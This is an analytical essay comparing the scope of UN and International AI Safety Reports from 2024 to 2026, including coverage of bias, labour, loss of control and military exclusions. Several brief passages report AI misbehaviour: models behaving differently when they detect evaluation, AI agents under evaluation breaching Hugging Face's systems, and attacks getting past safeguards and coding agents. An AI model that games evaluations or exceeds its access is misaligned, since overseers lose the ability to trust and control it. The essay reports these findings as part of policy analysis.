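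Apollo Research has an interest in a shared testing service, since testing is its business, but its argument is good. It expected that many countries would lack adequate testing of their own for at least five years, and a shared service would help them most. The final report includes parts of the idea, but no dedicated body for testing dangerous capabilities. The policy dialogue would let governments share major incidents voluntarily, and the global fund could pay for testing tools.

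In response to concerns about severe risks, the Advisory Body said it did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, so it concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks "based on science". It considered an international agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, as its terms of reference had invited it to. It decided not to recommend one for now, because the case was not yet strong enough and member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some of the groups it consulted disagreed and wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth".

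It did describe what might change its mind:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- AI systems that investigators cannot trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of superintelligence, which it did not see in the AI of 2024.

The United Nations report devotes about four pages to severe risks, drawing lessons from nuclear inspections, aviation safety and financial regulation. Most of this discussion covers how the world might respond to a grave danger, with very little on how such a danger could arise or how likely it is.

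*Governing AI for Humanity* recognises a weakness in this answer, warning that AI is so fast and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". Its solution is for the scientific panel to monitor for threats. This could work only if the panel noticed the danger early and governments then agreed to act. The report sets no measurable threshold that would oblige them to do so.

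The thin coverage of loss of control is probably due more to the decision to focus on the near term than to the report's breadth. The Advisory Body gave military AI and children a full page each, so it could have given one to loss of control. A catastrophe expected in 2035 would be hard to cover in any report with an 18-month horizon, however narrow, but a broad report that looked further ahead could have included it.

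The UN created a scientific panel in 2025. Its co-chair, Maria Ressa, has since warned that risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high" (UN News, 2026).

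## The first International AI Safety Reports, 2024 and 2025

The Advisory Body wanted the UN's scientific panel to build on a report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report. Its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. Both cover far fewer kinds of AI than *Governing AI for Humanity*, but a similarly wide range of harms.

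### The commission and who decided the scope

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the last day of the Bletchley summit, describes the report that countries there had agreed to support. The report would have a "narrowly defined scope", reviewing the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It would summarise existing work without recommending policy or regulation. The government meant it to complement work at the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to inform the Advisory Body.

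Three boundaries therefore existed before Bengio had appointed a single writer: frontier systems, a focus on capabilities and risks, and no policy advice. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules from February 2024, divided up the remaining decisions:

- Bengio, as chair, had the final say on the scope, the wording and the choice of writers.
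- The writers and senior advisers, whom he appointed, came mostly from universities and research institutes.
- An Expert Advisory Panel advised him and commented on drafts. Governments nominated its members, as did the EU and the UN.
- A secretariat of UK officials, based at the government's AI Safety Institute, ran the administration and collected the panel's comments.

A UK government press release said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had helped to inspire the principles behind these rules, but the resemblance is limited. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). Members of Bengio's panel could not veto the text, but they could ask him to note their objection if they still disagreed with a near-final draft.

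In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel's members for "initially shaping the report's scope", but doesn't say which subjects they added or removed. The members included academics such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, the technology envoy whose office ran the Pulse Check survey at about the same time.

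The UK government states on its web page for the full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is too strong, because governments wrote the commission and chose the panel, and some nominated their own officials. The claim of independence is more convincing for the findings, since Bengio made the final decisions on them and says that the UK agreed to the writers' complete independence.

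### Which AI systems counted

Bengio's team was commissioned to write about frontier AI but wrote about general-purpose AI, concentrating on AI at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. Their examples in May 2024 were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. By January 2025 they were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold 3. In practice, the boundary was close to the UK's "match or exceed" definition, and it also moved as the most advanced AI improved.

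AlphaFold 3 is an odd member of that list because there is no common scale for comparing the capabilities of a chatbot and a program that predicts the structure of molecules. The team counted it because it can do many tasks within structural biology. The reclassification of DALL·E 3 also dates from the interim report, which came only seven months after the UK's discussion paper.

The definition applies to both models and systems. A model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product that people use, such as the ChatGPT app. In the full report, the rules are:

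- A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. It still counts after someone has adapted it to a narrower job.
- A system is general-purpose if it runs on a general-purpose model.

These rules cover more than they seem to. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One trained GPT-4o further on a small collection of CVs, and the other trained a simple program from scratch on its clients' past hiring decisions. Both products may have the same bias against women, but only the first is general-purpose AI. Likewise, a bank's loan-scoring software is in scope if it is built on a leading language model, but not if it is an older program.

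The reports do not assess the risks of narrow AI in their own right. They acknowledge that it can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice, but they draw on research about such cases only where it helps to explain general-purpose systems. The interim report gives three reasons for excluding narrow AI: the team had little time, general-purpose AI was advancing fastest, and the risks of general-purpose AI were less well understood. The full report drops the first reason and keeps the other two, which makes the exclusion a choice about priorities.

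In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio defended restricting its scope to general-purpose AI. He was confident that this was right, but admitted that the variety of AI systems makes it hard to separate any group of them cleanly.

### Military uses and autonomous weapons

Both introductions exclude military AI in a short, somewhat unclear passage at the end of the paragraph on narrow AI. The full report says that armed forces use narrow AI in various ways, gives lethal autonomous weapons as an example, and adds that "such topics are covered in other fora" and are out of scope. The interim report's wording is almost the same, but it also notes that these weapons are a very small part of what armies do with AI.

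The passage therefore clearly excludes autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether military use of a general-purpose model is in scope, for instance to summarise intelligence reports or suggest targets. The passage is only about narrow AI, so strictly it doesn't exclude this use, but neither edition has a section on it. The passage also doesn't name the other forums, so readers can't check whether they cover the subject.

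The malicious use category includes some harm by states. The full report mentions that state-sponsored hackers were exploring how to use AI to survey their targets, and it has a section on biological and chemical attacks.

This is the only excluded subject for which the team refer readers to another body. They also exclude benefits, policy and the effect of regulation on the speed of AI progress, but without a referral.

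### The range of harms

The rules of February 2024 required the team to be comprehensive about the risks of whatever systems were in scope. This explains how a report with a narrow choice of AI systems came to have thirteen sections on different risks. In January 2025 they were:

| Group | Sections |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks |
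| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; the global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright |

Each group includes harm that had already happened and harm that might happen within a few years. Bengio, the chair, described this as "a broad view on AI safety" in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the interim edition.

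Among malicious uses of AI, the evidence was strongest for fake content, such as fraud with cloned voices and sexual images made without consent, although there were no reliable figures on how often it occurred. The May 2024 report found no strong evidence that the AI of the day could help people make biological weapons. The January 2025 report described experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access. One company had also raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The 2025 report added that real attempts would still need considerable expertise and resources, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

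The malfunctions category includes both a chatbot that gives wrong legal advice and an AI system that escapes human control. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". According to the report, experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time could not do this, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

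The interim report also covers bias. Chinasa Okolo, one of its writers, says in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) that she contributed material on languages and cultures that are under-represented in training data. Most of that data is in English, so models do worse on questions about non-Western societies. The report also has a chapter on technical ways to make AI fairer and how they have failed. For example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of women of colour as American senators in the 1800s, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity without foreseeing requests for historical images.

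**Systemic risks** come from the wide use of general-purpose AI and take up more pages of the full report than either of the other groups. Some are directly related to safety in the ordinary sense. For example, if hospitals and banks all rely on the same few models, one flaw could disrupt them at the same time. The report also links copyright to safety, though the connection seems less direct. Companies facing legal uncertainty over their training data disclose less about it, which makes it harder for outsiders to study whether their models are safe.

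The breadth of coverage depends on published research, because the team summarised literature and did no experiments. They accepted work that had not been peer reviewed if it met their quality standards, one of which was influence among scientists. A harm that few well-known researchers had studied would be harder to cover, however serious it was.

### Why benefits and policy advice were left out

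The team says it concentrates on risks because people can enjoy the benefits of AI safely only if someone manages the risks. This is a reason to study risks, but not to leave out benefits. The commission explains the omission better, because it was for a report on capabilities and risks. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, similarly described the job as working out what could go wrong in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025).

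The full International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its focus on risks leaves out the benefits of AI, which it calls "vast", and it states that good policymaking has to consider both. A minister would find evidence there about errors hospital software might make, but not about patients it might save.

The commission also ruled out policy advice, and Bengio confirms in his blog post that he made no recommendations "as requested". The team argues that science cannot settle how much caution to show when a risk is uncertain, so elected governments should decide. Pouget and colleagues add that a scientific report prescribing solutions may lose credibility and get caught up in disputes between countries.

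It was hard to avoid recommendations entirely. The interim report says in its conclusion that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. This is a mild recommendation that few governments would oppose.

### The recorded disagreements

The main text of the interim report ends with a page of "differing views" from the panel. Both notes on the page are from Seoighe.

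In one, he objects to the tone, which he finds "excessively negative". He worries that policymakers will conclude that the outlook is bleak whatever they do, and then take the report less seriously.

The other is about scope. Seoighe wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information. He also wanted them to cover regulation that might reduce these harms, and human rights assessments before companies deploy AI. He called the lack of such assessments a significant omission. A full account of regulation would have been difficult to reconcile with the ban on policy advice.

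Nobody recorded an objection to leaving out narrow AI or autonomous weapons, but this is only weak evidence that everyone agreed. Noting a disagreement was optional, members may have won changes to earlier drafts, and officials may have preferred not to criticise a project their governments supported.

Seoighe was happier with the result in January 2025. He told Silicon Republic that in later versions the UK team had dealt with the Irish concern about human rights. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had also joined the project as a senior adviser. The full report's contents page lists no section on differing views.

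### What changed between the editions

The basic boundary stayed the same, but the team made several changes to what lay inside it and to who had a say:

- More people took part. The number of experts rose from 75 to 96, and the OECD gained a seat on the panel.
- Companies could comment. Bengio had kept private-sector representatives from contributing to the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel member worked for Sony. Fourteen companies reviewed the full report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. So did 19 civil society and research organisations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the scope of the Bletchley summit.
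- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, got their own section. The interim report had deliberately avoided a detailed discussion of them.
- "Dual use science risks" became "biological and chemical attacks", a more specific heading.
- The "global AI divide" became the "global AI R&D divide". In May 2024 Bengio had written that he would like the next report to discuss in more detail how the divide keeps people from sharing equally in AI's benefits. The new title points to a narrower subject, namely where companies and universities develop AI.
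- The chapter on fairness methods disappeared as a separate item, and the summary of the full report discusses ways to reduce bias under the risk itself.
- The team introduced the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may waste effort on a risk that never materialises, while governments that wait for proof may act too late.

The last change helps explain why the team covered risks with little evidence behind them. They give the example of cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report soon ran into the same problem. After the team stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, which beat all earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note warning that the risk assessments predated the announcement. He admitted that until recently he had thought o3's result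 on abstract reasoning was out of reach.

### Criticism of the scope

Pouget and colleagues published the most direct criticism of the interim report's scope in August 2024, after a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research centre. They praised the report, but thought the systems it chose covered "only a small slice of AI". It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects. They also argued that many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as its risks, and that the countries involved were mostly rich. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 30 on the panel.

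On procedure, they complained that the UK had set the rules by itself and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government gives a different account of at least the first point, saying that Bengio and the panel agreed the rules. Both accounts could be true if British officials wrote a draft and the panel accepted it. The team invited companies and civil society in the second edition, which answered part of the criticism about participation, but it did not widen the range of AI systems covered.

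In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, challenges how AI safety is understood. He draws on "system safety", a tradition that engineers developed for software in settings such as aviation. On this view, a model cannot be safe or unsafe on its own, because safety depends on how the model, its users, their instructions and the organisation around them work together.

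Dobbe mainly argues that the team confused safety with reliability, when a system can have either one without the other. A facial recognition system may identify people almost perfectly and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Similarly, the hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients could prevent the injury by requiring a nurse to check everyone with chest pain, without changing the model.

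The glossary of the full report supports Dobbe's argument. It defines the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of "harmful outputs", and defines a system as a set of technical components, leaving out the people who use it. The interim glossary was broader and connected safety with the protection and wellbeing of the population. The newer definition doesn't fit the full report, which also covers unemployment and market concentration, because these are not outputs of a model.

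Dobbe's criticism applies only in part, because the body of the report discusses competition between companies, the information that developers keep from governments, and the need to consider organisations and human factors. Dobbe acknowledges much of this, but objects that the report still concentrates on technical solutions. The ban on policy advice probably contributed to this focus, since a chapter on bans, staff training or working rules would have come close to telling governments what to do. However, such a chapter could have described how well these measures had worked without recommending them. Bengio did not answer Dobbe directly, but he had called the study of AI safety "socio-technical" in an earlier blog post, so the two may disagree less about the principle than about how far the report followed it.

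Dobbe also complained that the team listed risks without explaining how they had chosen them or whether the list was complete. This criticism is largely right. The rules show who could decide, and the forewords show that the panel had input, but neither edition explains why copyright got a section and children's dependence on chatbots, for example, did not.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, argued in February 2025 that the wider debate had moved from evidence towards conjecture about existential risk. But Ali (2025) reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that he considered this report an important overview based on evidence, and valued its account of where experts disagree. Kapoor is not a neutral judge, because he led the section on open models. But that section assesses how much danger a model adds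 to what already exists, which is a useful check on speculation. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students showed that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Kapoor, all the information involved was also on Wikipedia, so the exercise did not show that the chatbot had increased the risk.

Although Pouget and colleagues had called the choice of systems narrow, they also warned that a broader report would take longer and give countries more to disagree about. Governments such as those of the UK and the United States, they added, might feel that it diluted the discussion of risk. They proposed two reports instead. The UN and its member states would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and independent scientists would assess the most advanced AI every year. The next edition, the *International AI Safety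 Report 2026* (2026), moved closer to the second kind of report by narrowing its scope.

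## The 2026 International AI Safety Report's narrower focus

Bengio's team published two shorter reports, called Key Updates, between the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, their article in Transformer, explains why. When the January edition came out, models that reason step by step before answering were new, and it was unclear what they would lead to. By October, millions of people were using them every day.

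### The Key Updates

The UK government published the first update in October 2025. After describing new capabilities, it covers "selected risk areas where significant new evidence has emerged". There are five:

- Biological weapons. In one study, language models solved problems with virology laboratory protocols better than 94% of the experts tested.
- Cyberattacks and defence. In a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software.
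- AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting personal relationships. Some services reported tens of millions of active users.
- Jobs. Many people used AI at work, but overall employment and wages had changed little.
- Monitoring and control. In laboratory tests, some models could tell that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

Four of these subjects had sections in the January edition, and companions were new. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment had sections in January but not in the update. An update reports only what has changed, so their absence alone doesn't show that the team had lost interest in them.

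The second update, which came out on 25 November according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. The technical methods mainly aim to prevent misuse and malfunctions. The update, which an independent team wrote and the UK government published, reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. It leaves society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to the next full edition.

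The team may have chosen a narrower focus before writing either update. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and the same two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked on the updates and the new edition.

### The definition of emerging risks

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep general-purpose AI as the scope of their report but focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

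The change therefore affects the harms the report covers much more than the systems it covers. For example, hiring software built on GPT-4o is still in scope, but the report no longer has a section covering the software's possible bias against women.

The "emerging" category covers present harms as well as possible future ones. It includes scams and sexual images made without consent, which are well documented, and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues thought was beyond the AI systems of the time.

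The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives two reasons for its narrower focus. The first is that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high. Governments have to decide whether to act before the evidence is clear, and this is hardest where scientists understand least. This is a good reason to study loss of control, but it doesn't explain every subject the report covers. Bengio and colleagues kept AI-generated media, although they say the evidence of harm from it is now robust.

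The second reason is that other bodies, including the UN Scientific Panel, would assess AI's broader effects. The panel has since covered some of the dropped subjects. Its July 2026 report has seven domains, which include environmental implications and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also covers frontier risks, rather than leaving them to Bengio's team. In September it published a brief on loss of control, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes how a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it combined in a real system. Two international bodies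 now assess loss of control, while a subject that Bengio's team dropped may have only one. The incident does support the team's first reason for narrowing its focus, since it shows how quickly the evidence on frontier risks can change.

### What the team dropped, kept and added

The 2026 edition has eight sections on particular risks, down from thirteen in the 2025 edition. The page counts below come from each edition's contents page, and some headings changed slightly.

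| Risk | Pages, January 2025 | Pages, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and its criminal use | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | None |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | None | 7 |
| Global divide in AI research and development | 4 | None |
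| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | None |
| Environment | 11 | None |
| Privacy | 5 | None |
| Copyright | 5 | None |

The footnote on the narrower scope lists four of the six dropped subjects as examples, but not the research divide or market concentration. The section on the environment had been the longest of the thirteen.

The report still covers parts of some dropped subjects under other headings. The labour section discusses inequality between countries and cites an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. The chapter on risk management mentions copyright because companies that keep their training data secret may be hiding the use of copyrighted work.

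The 2026 International AI Safety Report is narrower than the 2025 edition, but it does not give the remaining subjects more space. The seven subjects that appear in both editions took up 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026. The 2026 edition omits 38 pages of risk sections, adds seven pages on autonomy and is shorter overall, which may still be better for ministers with little time to read it. It also has a new eight-page section on societal resilience, the subject held over from the second update.

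### Pages across the three editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition of May 2024, used the same three groups of risks. This allows a comparison over a longer period:

| Group | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 6 pages (27%) | 26 pages (30%) | 26 pages (51%) |
| Malfunctions | 7 pages (32%) | 22 pages (25%) | 13 pages (25%) |
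| Systemic risks | 9 pages (41%) | 39 pages (45%) | 12 pages (24%) |
| Total | 22 pages | 87 pages | 51 pages |

Coverage of malicious use grew from 6 pages in the first edition to 26 in January 2025, when the whole report became much longer, so the narrower focus of 2026 did not cause this growth. Systemic risks grew at the same rate in that period and were still the largest group. In 2026, malicious use stayed at 26 pages, and its share rose to about half because the other two groups shrank.

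Page counts are a rough measure. The editions have different layouts, and a half-empty page counts as a full one. Figures also take up space, and the seven pages on autonomy include three of them and a box about AI companions. Some subjects, such as copyright, can also come up outside their own sections. A longer section doesn't necessarily reflect greater concern, since a disputed risk may need more explanation than a grave one that everybody accepts.

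Coverage of systemic risks fell from 39 pages to 12 and five sections disappeared, which is too large a change for layout to explain. The drop from ten pages to eight on loss of control could easily be due to layout or editing.

### Whether labour and autonomy are emerging risks

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines emerging risks by the frontier of AI capabilities, but it defines systemic risks by the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. Systemic risks can come from AI that is no longer at the frontier, because a technology often changes society most when it has become cheap and ordinary. Both remaining systemic risks raise this problem.

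The case for including jobs is fairly strong. Economists disagree about the long-term effects partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, which depends on what future frontier systems can do. If it does, wages and employment could fall significantly.

The effects on work seen so far depend less on frontier models. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. An employer could replace a junior copywriter today with a model much less capable than the best. Bengio and colleagues also expect the effects to depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, which may have little to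 do with the newest model's capabilities.

Human autonomy fits the definition less well. By autonomy, Bengio and colleagues mean people's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. They describe three main ways in which AI might weaken it:

- People may lose skills that they stop practising. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Software that helps with diagnosis does not have to be a frontier model, or even general-purpose.
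- People may trust a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers had already found this in aviation, with automated systems that did not use AI at all.
- Some users may become emotionally dependent on chatbots. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be roughly a million people if 700 million use it each week. Evidence on AI companions is mixed, and their effects seem to depend on the user, the design of the chatbot and how people use it.

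Bengio and colleagues link some effects on people to frontier AI risks. They suggest that people whose judgement has weakened may be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, although they call effects on this scale highly speculative. They add, in the section on loss of control, that people who grow attached to AI systems might try to remove restrictions on them.

Read strictly, the definition of emerging risks covers only those that the most advanced models create or make much worse. This would exclude most of the section on autonomy and much of the current evidence on jobs. A looser reading covers any risk that may grow as AI improves, which includes labour and autonomy but also some of the subjects that the team dropped.

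Energy use is the clearest example of a subject the narrower focus left out. In his note on OpenAI's o3 model at the front of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that the results were relevant to "potential labour market impacts, loss of control risk, and energy use among others". The 2026 report treated labour market impacts and loss of control as emerging risks and gave them sections, but did not do the same for the environment. According to the report, developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, partly because they expect more computing power to produce better models. Electricity use therefore seems at least as directly linked to frontier AI as automation bias is.

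The definition therefore can't explain the list of subjects without further judgements. Uncertainty better explains the inclusion of labour and autonomy, since economists disagree about jobs and research on AI companions is at an early stage. But Bengio and colleagues don't compare the subjects they kept with the ones they dropped, so a reader can't tell why they added autonomy and dropped the environment. Dobbe's complaint that the 2025 edition did not explain how the team chose its risks also applies to the 2026 edition.

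### The use of the Bletchley Declaration

To support the new focus, Bengio and colleagues quote the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which states that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and give misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity as examples. They add that the declaration also recognised broader impacts, including on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

Bengio and colleagues' account of the declaration is accurate but selective. The declaration discusses everyday harms before frontier AI and calls human rights, fairness and privacy critically important. Bengio and colleagues reverse the order and leave out that phrase, so these subjects look more like an addition to the declaration than part of its opening.

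A better argument for the narrower focus is that the shared agenda in the Bletchley declaration was for frontier AI, and the governments that commissioned the report at the same summit wanted a narrow scope. The 2026 edition is closer in scope to that original commission than the 2025 edition, which had eleven pages on the environment.

The declaration explains less well why the report keeps the two systemic risks. Neither unemployment nor emotional dependence on a chatbot is an obvious case of misuse, loss of control or weak cybersecurity. If the passage justifies dropping bias, it would seem to justify dropping these risks too.

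### Reactions and the case for specialising

Governments publicly supported the 2026 edition. According to the report's page on Bengio's website, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The United States had a member on the 2025 panel but is not among the countries listed for 2026. Its absence is not evidence that it objected to the report's scope, since a government may stay out of such a project for many reasons.

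The ministers who wrote forewords did not object to the narrower focus. But India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and described the edition as covering "concentration of power", which no longer had a section.

Thirty civil society and research organisations reviewed a draft, up from 19 for the previous edition. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, both critics of the Bletchley summit. Dobbe was an informal reviewer. The reviewers didn't necessarily approve of the final report, and the acknowledgements don't record any comments they made about the dropped subjects.

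The press covered the findings on autonomy. Computer Weekly reported on the study of clinicians, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* covered automation bias along with falling demand for entry-level workers. Journalists evidently thought these subjects would interest their readers, though the subjects are hard to fit into the definition of emerging risks.

Some of the main arguments for and against specialising are older than the 2026 edition. That edition and the UN panel partly follow a 2024 proposal by Pouget and colleagues for two separate reports. Specialists can work more quickly, and they don't need 30 countries to agree on what AI means for farming or schools. For example, a small team produced the Key Updates, which came out only six weeks apart.

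During the Bletchley debate, civil society groups argued that a focus on the frontier draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. That criticism also applies to the 2026 edition, though it is weaker than it was against the summit's original agenda because the edition covers fraud, sexual images and job losses. The criticism is stronger on bias, since nothing in the 2026 edition suggests that language models had stopped discriminating. A government that wanted the team's assessment of bias would have to go back to the 2025 edition, whose evidence ends in December 2024.

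That gap would matter less if the UN panel covered the subject in similar depth, but the panel had produced no such assessment by the India summit in February 2026. The 2026 report could have included a one-page summary of each dropped subject, noting what had changed since 2025. These six pages would have added little to a main text of about 145 pages, and would have kept the old sections usable until the UN's work was ready.

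The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Second key update* (2025) still counted only two Key Updates after its June 2026 revision, both published before the narrower 2026 edition.

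## The UN scientific panel's 2026 reports

When Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report, it left AI's broader effects partly to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a shorter paper on loss of control that September. It is allowed to study almost any civilian use of AI, so the scope of both documents was largely its members' choice.

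### Resolution 79/325

The panel's founding text is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The main rules are:

- Members. Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.
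- Selection. The Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. The list has to balance regions and genders and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.
- Task. The panel summarises existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in one report a year. It can add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. Its work should be relevant to policy without prescribing any.
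- Conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so.
- Money. States, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which have to be public.

The UN panel's task includes opportunities and is not defined by a class of AI, whereas governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report to cover only the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

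The General Assembly adopted most of the Advisory Body's 2024 recommendations, including the size of the panel and the annual report. It dropped the quarterly digests on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals. It also left out the proposal that international law guide which risks the panel treats as relevant, so members have more freedom to study risks that few treaties address.

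The Republic reports that the UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by its telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO. The General Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026, and their term ends in February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Trump administration complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States nevertheless has two members, as do China and Germany, which is the most that the rules allow. Eight members come from African countries.

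### The exclusion of military AI

The resolution excludes military AI. Its opening paragraph states that the panel's activities are "limited to the non-military domain". The General Assembly arrived at this wording in steps, which the published drafts record:

- In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" only describes the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which states had promised to create the panel.
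- In the third revision, which the United Nations dated 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The phrase still does not mention what the panel may do.
- In the fourth, of 17 July, the United Nations text limits the activities of the panel too. The final version is almost identical.

Under the second revision, the panel might have been able to assess an army's use of AI to choose targets, but by the fourth it clearly could not. The drafts don't show whether the pressure for this change came from military powers, from states that wanted to keep weapons talks in other forums, or from both.

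The United Nations panel interprets the limit on military topics fairly broadly. Its preliminary report excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks, so it covers a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen but not a government's weapons programme. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The panel describes at some length how the latest models find flaws in software that critical infrastructure relies on, and a hostile state's military hackers could exploit the same flaws.

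### What governments wanted from the panel

The negotiating positions on the panel's independence are better documented. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to be able to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Global North countries firmly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. The selection rules look like a compromise, since governments may nominate candidates but the Secretary-General draws up the list. Oweke spoke for one side, so the other might describe its own motives differently.

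According to Oweke, both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies because industry pays for much of AI research and has little reason to fund work on social harm. He doubts they succeeded, because four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because the agencies compete for money and mandates. Governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office alone, but in practice that office has a large role. Its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and his staff handle fundraising and communications. Staff from the UN's university help with drafting and answer to the panel on content.

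Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution. This matters for scope because nobody outside the panel approves its list of subjects, whereas governments help define the IPCC's questions. Governments still have some influence over the UN panel. It has offered to take on new tasks that they set, and the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

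### The seven domains

The panel wrote the preliminary report in about three months. It states that it does not try to cover every opportunity and risk, only some of the most pressing. After an overview, the United Nations report presents findings in seven domains:

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Progress in AI has not slowed and may be accelerating |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI-enabled platforms track food security in more than 90 countries |
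| Economy | Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ about tenfold |
| Security, systems and environment | Attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded in up to 84% of attempts |
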